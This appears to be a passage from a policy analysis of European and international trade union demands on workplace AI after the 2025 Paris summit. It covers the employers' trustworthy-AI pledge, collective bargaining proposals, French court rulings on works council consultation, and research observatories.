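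In its statement to the OECD's June 2025 ministerial meeting, TUAC (2025) had high hopes for a forthcoming recommendation on AI in the labour market. It wanted the recommendation to steer governments towards comprehensive regulation, with a specific duty on employers to engage in dialogue over AI. It also wanted national law to ensure that someone is accountable when AI does harm and that workers can obtain redress.

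TUAC's more unusual proposal was to give workers a right to collect and combine workplace data themselves, so that they can see how their employer uses new technology. Unions would have a formal role in gathering their members' data for this purpose. A union of delivery riders could, for example, pool members' records to check whether an app pays some of them less for the same trip.

It is unclear whether the OECD ever adopted the recommendation. In February 2026 it published a separate text, its due diligence guidance for responsible AI. Due diligence here means the steps a company takes to find, prevent and deal with harm from its business. TUAC had supported work on the guidance from the outset, and predicted in 2025 that it would help companies detect specific risks and act on them.

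The published OECD guidance badly disappointed TUAC. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC general secretary Veronica Nilsson complained that the OECD had explicitly chosen not to discuss particular risks. The guidance did not mention the risks AI poses to workers, and it treated the involvement of unions and others as a matter of sharing information and consulting. Nilsson called it "little more than a collection of broadly available information".

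Her strongest point is about usefulness. A voluntary standard helps a union only if it is specific enough for the union to show that a company has fallen short. If the guidance had told companies to check whether monitoring software flags union activity, a union could ask an employer for the results of that check. A union can do much less with general advice to manage risks.

### The case against new rules

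At the summit, Macron promised to simplify European rules and bring the continent back into step with the rest of the world, so that companies would develop and invest in AI there. His position was milder than Vance's attack on regulation, but it suggested little support for the new directive the unions wanted.

Employers' organisations mainly argue that good jobs come from successful companies and that the law already covers the problem. BusinessEurope (2026), the European employers' confederation, told the Commission that "Quality jobs are a result of competitiveness". In *Quality Jobs Act* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry association, likewise wanted the EU to prioritise streamlining the rules. In *Competitive companies create quality jobs* (2026), BDA, the German employers' confederation, objected to placing AI under "even more bureaucracy" when numerous EU and national rules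 already applied to it.

The argument about competitiveness is weaker than it sounds. A company has to survive to employ anyone, but a profitable one can still monitor its staff intrusively. The ETUC replied that technology does not raise productivity by itself. In *Europe must shape AI before it reshapes Europe’s jobs*, published in March 2026, its general secretary, Esther Lynch, said that chief executives had failed to reinvest rising profits in the technology and training that would raise productivity. Aloisi and De Stefano cite some evidence that involving staff need not reduce output. In an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved the quality of jobs. The sample was small, and the experiment tested consultation rather than a legal duty to consult.

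The employers' argument about existing law is stronger, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act both apply to many of these systems. But the two laws leave gaps. A program can handle personal data lawfully and still set a picking rate that nobody can keep up for a whole shift, a point Aloisi and De Stefano make in more general terms. The AI Act does not cover software that falls outside its definition of AI, even if that software allocates shifts. A fairly short directive could fill these gaps, so the employers' argument is a better case for a narrow law than for no law.

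The unions sometimes expect too much of a directive. In the letter, Schömann wanted it to prevent job displacement, and Lynch called for law while warning that Europe could lose between five and nine million jobs. The ETUC reached that range by assuming that 10 to 15 per cent of the 50 to 60 million exposed jobs would be lost, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. Rules on human review would protect an employee from an unfair automated dismissal but would not stop an employer from closing a whole department.

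### A year after Paris

On 11 February 2026, the French Labour Ministry held a conference to mark the summit's anniversary, where FO spoke alongside the ITUC and the ETUC. The next day, FO issued a statement titled *Sommet mondial sur l’IA en France : enfin des actes ?* ("World AI summit in France: action at last?"), which misdates the summit to 2024.

FO again asked for a French law and an EU directive to strictly regulate AI in the workplace. It wanted both before upcoming standard-setting talks at the ILO, presumably the last round on platform work that June. It complained of a "wave of deregulation" in Europe and France in the name of simplification, and of a retreat on the duty of vigilance, which requires large companies to look for abuses among their suppliers. FO was also taking its demands to the G7, which France chaired in 2026.

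## Bargaining over AI at work, the employers' pledge and the observatories

Even a good directive would leave many details to each workplace, such as how far ahead a supermarket posts its rotas or whether a call centre can discipline staff over a software score. The unions wanted to settle these details by collective bargaining, but they differed on how much power they needed.

### What the unions wanted to bargain over

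The CGT asked for the most. Besides the veto over an employer's AI strategy and the settings of its tools, it wanted union representatives to have a right to make counter-proposals and to call in experts before and after an employer deploys AI. Employers would have to negotiate over the deployment, including how to share the financial gains, which the CGT thought should reach workers through pay, royalties, shorter hours and training.

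It also proposed that individual workers have the right to take back control from an AI tool at any time, to hold the intellectual property rights in data they create at work, to be trained in AI, and to be protected from algorithmic surveillance.

The expert review after deployment is probably the most useful of these ideas, because software keeps changing after an employer installs it, and a single negotiation before launch would miss those changes. *AI kommer i små steg* (Feldbaum, 2026) describes this problem at Boliden, a Swedish mining company. The local branch of Unionen, a white-collar union, negotiated limits on a positioning system so that managers couldn't use it to watch individuals and comment on their toilet breaks. But its representative, Andreas Mårtensson, wondered whether, after five years of updates, the branch would still have the system it had negotiated. He also asked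 whether a union should negotiate when Microsoft Teams starts showing where people are.

The veto is harder to defend. The CGT does not explain who would settle a deadlock, or which union would hold the veto in a company with several. One union could block a tool that most of the staff wanted. The argument for a veto is that without one, managers can hear every objection and still go ahead.

The CFDT was more concerned with why bargaining over technology is so rare. Managers regard the choice of technology as theirs and prefer to present it as purely technical, according to its *Le numérique au travail* (2024), published two months before the summit. Staff representatives often don't know the vocabulary and feel overwhelmed. The CFDT wanted more training for them, earlier involvement of the workers who will use the tools, and a discussion of how productivity gains should feed into pay, jobs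 and working conditions. Representatives would still need training if they had a veto, since they can't tell when to block a system they don't understand.

UNI Global Union and TUAC also put bargaining at the centre of their demands. In June 2025, TUAC (2025) held a round table on AI at work with Business at OECD, its employer counterpart, during the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. It presented two examples. In Norway, so many workers belong to unions that collective agreements can require employers to include worker representatives when adopting AI. In the United States, the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, has partnered with Microsoft to discuss workers' needs and include their views in developing AI.

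The Norwegian agreements bind the employer that installs the software, whereas the partnership with Microsoft, as TUAC describes it, is a dialogue with a software maker. That dialogue gives an American office worker no new rights against her manager, but it may influence how Microsoft designs a product, which her local union could hardly do alone. TUAC also had a reason to promote the partnership, because its president, Liz Shuler, also led the AFL-CIO.

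### How many agreements cover AI

TUAC admitted at the round table that too many workers have no collective agreement. It proposed that governments make it easier to form unions, which would take years even if governments agreed.

Where unions do exist, few seem to have negotiated over AI. An older survey in 32 countries found that 20 per cent of unions had agreements that directly addressed AI and over 40 per cent were negotiating over it, according to UNI Global Union's *UNI ICTS and P&M put trade unions at the forefront*. The percentages are of unions, not workers, so a union with one small agreement presumably counts as much as a union with fifty.

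The most recent figures come from Sweden, where the law requires employers to raise important changes with unions. Feldbaum reports that 83 per cent of Unionen's workplace branches said in 2026 that their workplace had introduced AI. Only 16 per cent had discussed or negotiated its introduction, or planned to. Unionen's head of negotiations, Martin Wästfelt, said employers more often introduced AI without negotiating.

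If Swedish unions are struggling to keep up, most others are probably doing worse. France had no national agreement on AI between unions and employers in November 2025, according to *Le développement du dialogue social technologique en France* (2025), a report by Anact, the French public agency for working conditions. Anact added that companies did not always inform or consult their works councils about digital changes, and that systematic negotiations were even rarer. In an EU survey of October 2026 cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42 per cent of small and medium-sized companies, including some slightly larger ones, were already using AI or algorithmic management.

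### The employers' pledge

Over 70 employers signed the Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work at the summit. The idea behind it was that a voluntary promise from the employer could be better than nothing for workers without an agreement. The French Ministry of Labour set aside half an hour for statements of support at its conference on 10 February.

The text, the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), commits companies to six aims:

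- promoting social dialogue;
- investing in workers' skills;
- protecting health, safety, autonomy and dignity;
- preventing discrimination;
- protecting workers' privacy;
- spreading the benefits of AI across companies and their supply chains.

In the pledge, companies promise to "promote social dialogue, with worker representatives" in decisions about adopting, deploying and assessing AI, "including through collective bargaining". This covers a system's whole life, as the CGT wanted. But "promote" is a weak word, because a company could invite staff representatives to a presentation and say that it had promoted dialogue. The pledge also does not commit a company without a union to recognise one, although it says that the use of AI must respect freedom of association.

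The pledge is more specific about data workers, the people who prepare material for AI systems, for example by labelling images. Signatories are supposed to require their AI suppliers to respect global labour standards for these workers, including "living wages", usually understood as enough for a decent basic standard of living. If a French bank wrote this into its contract with a chatbot company, the company would have to look at what its subcontractors in Nairobi pay. That could help workers whom French law does not reach. However, the pledge does not define a living wage for any country or specify who would check compliance.

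Other parts of the pledge promise more than an employer can deliver. Companies are supposed to ensure that AI "eliminates biases in recruitment", which nobody knows how to guarantee, and to "enforce regulatory frameworks", which is normally a job for governments.

The pledge provides for no outside audit and no penalty for companies that do nothing. An international working group was to propose a limited list of progress indicators by September 2025. One possible indicator was the share of a company's AI systems that it had discussed with unions. Companies would then assess themselves, and the results "can be consolidated" into a joint presentation at the 2026 G7 summit in France.

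Even the signatories are hard to identify. The ministry's English text has a heading for the first signatories, but the only thing under it is a note saying that company logos go there. KPMG France's *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail*, a company announcement, says that the accounting firm joined the pledge alongside 29 members of Impact AI, a business network. This accounts for fewer than half of the employers, and the announcement doesn't name the 29. A union may therefore not know that its employer signed a pledge it could cite.

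The indicators do not seem to have appeared either. *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, a paper from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, examined how existing company reporting could measure the six aims. It found usable indicators for subjects such as training and social dialogue, but critical gaps on the risks and opportunities of AI itself. It recommended a Franco-Canadian forum to develop voluntary indicators for the pledge, which suggests that the working group had not yet produced them.

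There is also no sign of the joint presentation. The G7 labour ministers met union and employer leaders in Geneva in June 2026, but their communiqué (G7, 2026) does not mention the pledge. On AI, the ministers announced an online hub, hosted by the OECD, that will compare training programmes. The G7 leaders met at Evian a week later and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess what advanced AI could affect, including labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The pledge said only that a joint presentation was possible, so the lack of one does not strictly break it.

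### An invented example: software that writes the rota

A hypothetical French chain of garden centres with 600 employees buys software that forecasts customer numbers and writes the rota. It tests the software in four shops for several months and plans to use it in all its shops by spring. Staff worry that they will learn their shifts too late to arrange childcare and that part-timers will lose hours.

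If the chain had signed the pledge, staff representatives could cite it when asking managers for talks and embarrass the chain if it refused, but they could not use the pledge to force it to negotiate. If the chain had not signed, they would not have even that leverage.

Under the CGT's proposals, the union could call in an expert before a trial of rota software and propose that the software finalise every rota three weeks ahead. It could veto the whole project, or only the setting that allows changes the day before a shift. Managers would have to negotiate over the savings, and the union might ask for longer contracts for part-timers. A second expert review a year later could check whether part-timers had lost hours.

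Existing French law gives staff less than this, but considerably more than the pledge. A company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council (CSE), an elected staff body, before it introduces new technology. The council can bring in an expert and then gives an opinion, which managers can ignore but must wait for before they start. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*, this wait may delay a project by one month, or two if there is an expert.

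On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit closed, a court in Nanterre, just outside Paris, ruled on whether this duty applies to a trial run. The company in the case had told its works council in January 2024 about plans for new AI applications, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The council asked several times for a formal consultation, did not get one, and went to court, according to the French labour law journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025). Management then opened a consultation, but some of the tools were already in use.

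The company described this as a pilot phase, but the judge disagreed. *Intelligence artificielle*, a note on the case (number 24/01457) by the law firm CMS, explains that staff had been using some of the tools for several months, so the project counted as a first implementation rather than a simple experiment. The court suspended the tools until the consultation was over, and Ogletree Deakins reports that it also fined the company.

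The garden centres' trial looks similar, since staff in four shops would be working to the new rotas for months. Their works council would have a good chance of stopping the software until the council had given its opinion. The law is less clear about a very short test. If two managers spent a week comparing the software's rotas with their own, and no staff worked to the software's version, a court might see only an experiment. Semaine sociale Lamy points out that a council consulted before a trial has no results to judge, but one consulted afterwards may find that the company has already made up its mind.

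Other courts have followed Nanterre. In July 2025, a court in Créteil suspended a press group's use of generative AI tools. The decision was the first to rely expressly on the introduction of new technology, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. A lawsuit can also pause a rollout before the court rules. After the works council of CS Group France sued in November 2025 over software for managing skills and staffing, the company suspended the rollout until the judge decided, according to the judgment of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026).

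In February 2026, a Paris court held that a company did not need to consult its council about Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant, because the project was not important enough, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*. Software that decides when people work should be a stronger case for consultation than an assistant that helps with some of their tasks. But a company could introduce a general assistant and give it more to do later, which is much the same problem as Boliden's updates.

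Aloisi and De Stefano argue that hearing about a system shortly before installation gives workers no real influence, and that bargaining should cover its introduction and design. They are mostly right, because the garden centre chain has already paid for its software by the time the council gives an opinion. The council's main leverage is delay. If the chain needs the new rotas in time for its busiest season, it may agree to three weeks' notice rather than risk a suspension. The law does not oblige the chain to agree to this, and a council without a lawyer or much confidence may never ask for it.

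### The network of observatories

The works council's expert would also want to know what happened to staff at other shops with similar software. The network of observatories launched at the summit could in principle provide this information. Kumar (2026), in *AI@Work Labs*, describes it as a voluntary platform on which publicly funded observatories, private companies and non-profit organisations share evidence about AI and algorithmic management. It aims to make national studies easier to compare and to reduce the digital divide between countries. The ILO and the OECD run it, and the ILO's research director, Fredrickson, says in *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* that the French government leads it with them.

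Much of this research was under way before the summit, which mainly gave the bodies doing it a common structure. One member of the network is a group of five research labs in France, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Poland that had been working together since February 2024. The French lab, LaborIA, dates from 2021 and involves unions and employers.

Kumar, who leads the group of labs, says that international networks like the observatories mostly produce consolidated statistics from the top down. The labs want to study particular workplaces and pay more attention to employees who are not managers. The garden centre's council needs this kind of evidence, since a national estimate of how many retail jobs AI might affect doesn't cover rotas. But the labs' first annual report, published by January 2026, was mostly a review of other people's research and a survey of the labs themselves. It is unclear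 what the wider network has published together.

The network has no power over employers. Its value to unions depends on whether they can influence what it studies. The CGT had asked the French government to permanently fund AI research at IRES, an economic and social research institute that works for the unions.

### The unions' verdicts

UNI Global Union gave the warmest response to the pledge. Three days after the summit, it called the pledge one of the event's significant outcomes, and Christy Hoffman commended the first signatories for their leadership. But she also called it "not a replacement for regulation, but a complement". She wanted unions and employers to follow it with more bargaining for workers affected by AI and for those who supply its data.

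The CGT had already judged observatories and company commitments insufficient before the summit began. Neither the CGT nor UNI thought that voluntary promises were enough, but they differ on whether such promises are worth celebrating, probably because they represent different workers. UNI has members in many countries with weak labour law and has spent years turning multinationals' general promises into signed agreements. A clause on living wages gives it something to raise with a company that buys data work in Kenya. The CGT represents workers in France, where a works council can already get a court to suspend an AI project, so the pledge offered its members very little. Later events support the CGT's view, since Hoffman's hopes depended on follow-up and there is hardly any trace of it.

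The ETUC, TUAC and the CFDT do not seem to have published a comparable judgement on the pledge, but their later demands suggest they did not think it had settled much. A month after the summit, the ETUC called for binding minimum standards. At TUAC's round table in June 2025, unions called on governments to require that workers be consulted on AI. The CFDT was still backing a directive in 2026.

At an OECD meeting in November 2026, TUAC again raised the rights of data workers. It called for stronger labour rights throughout the AI supply chain and warned that people who label data still face obstacles to forming unions and bargaining, according to its *Technology and digital policy*. The pledge's signatories had promised in February 2025 to require their suppliers to respect these workers' fundamental labour rights.
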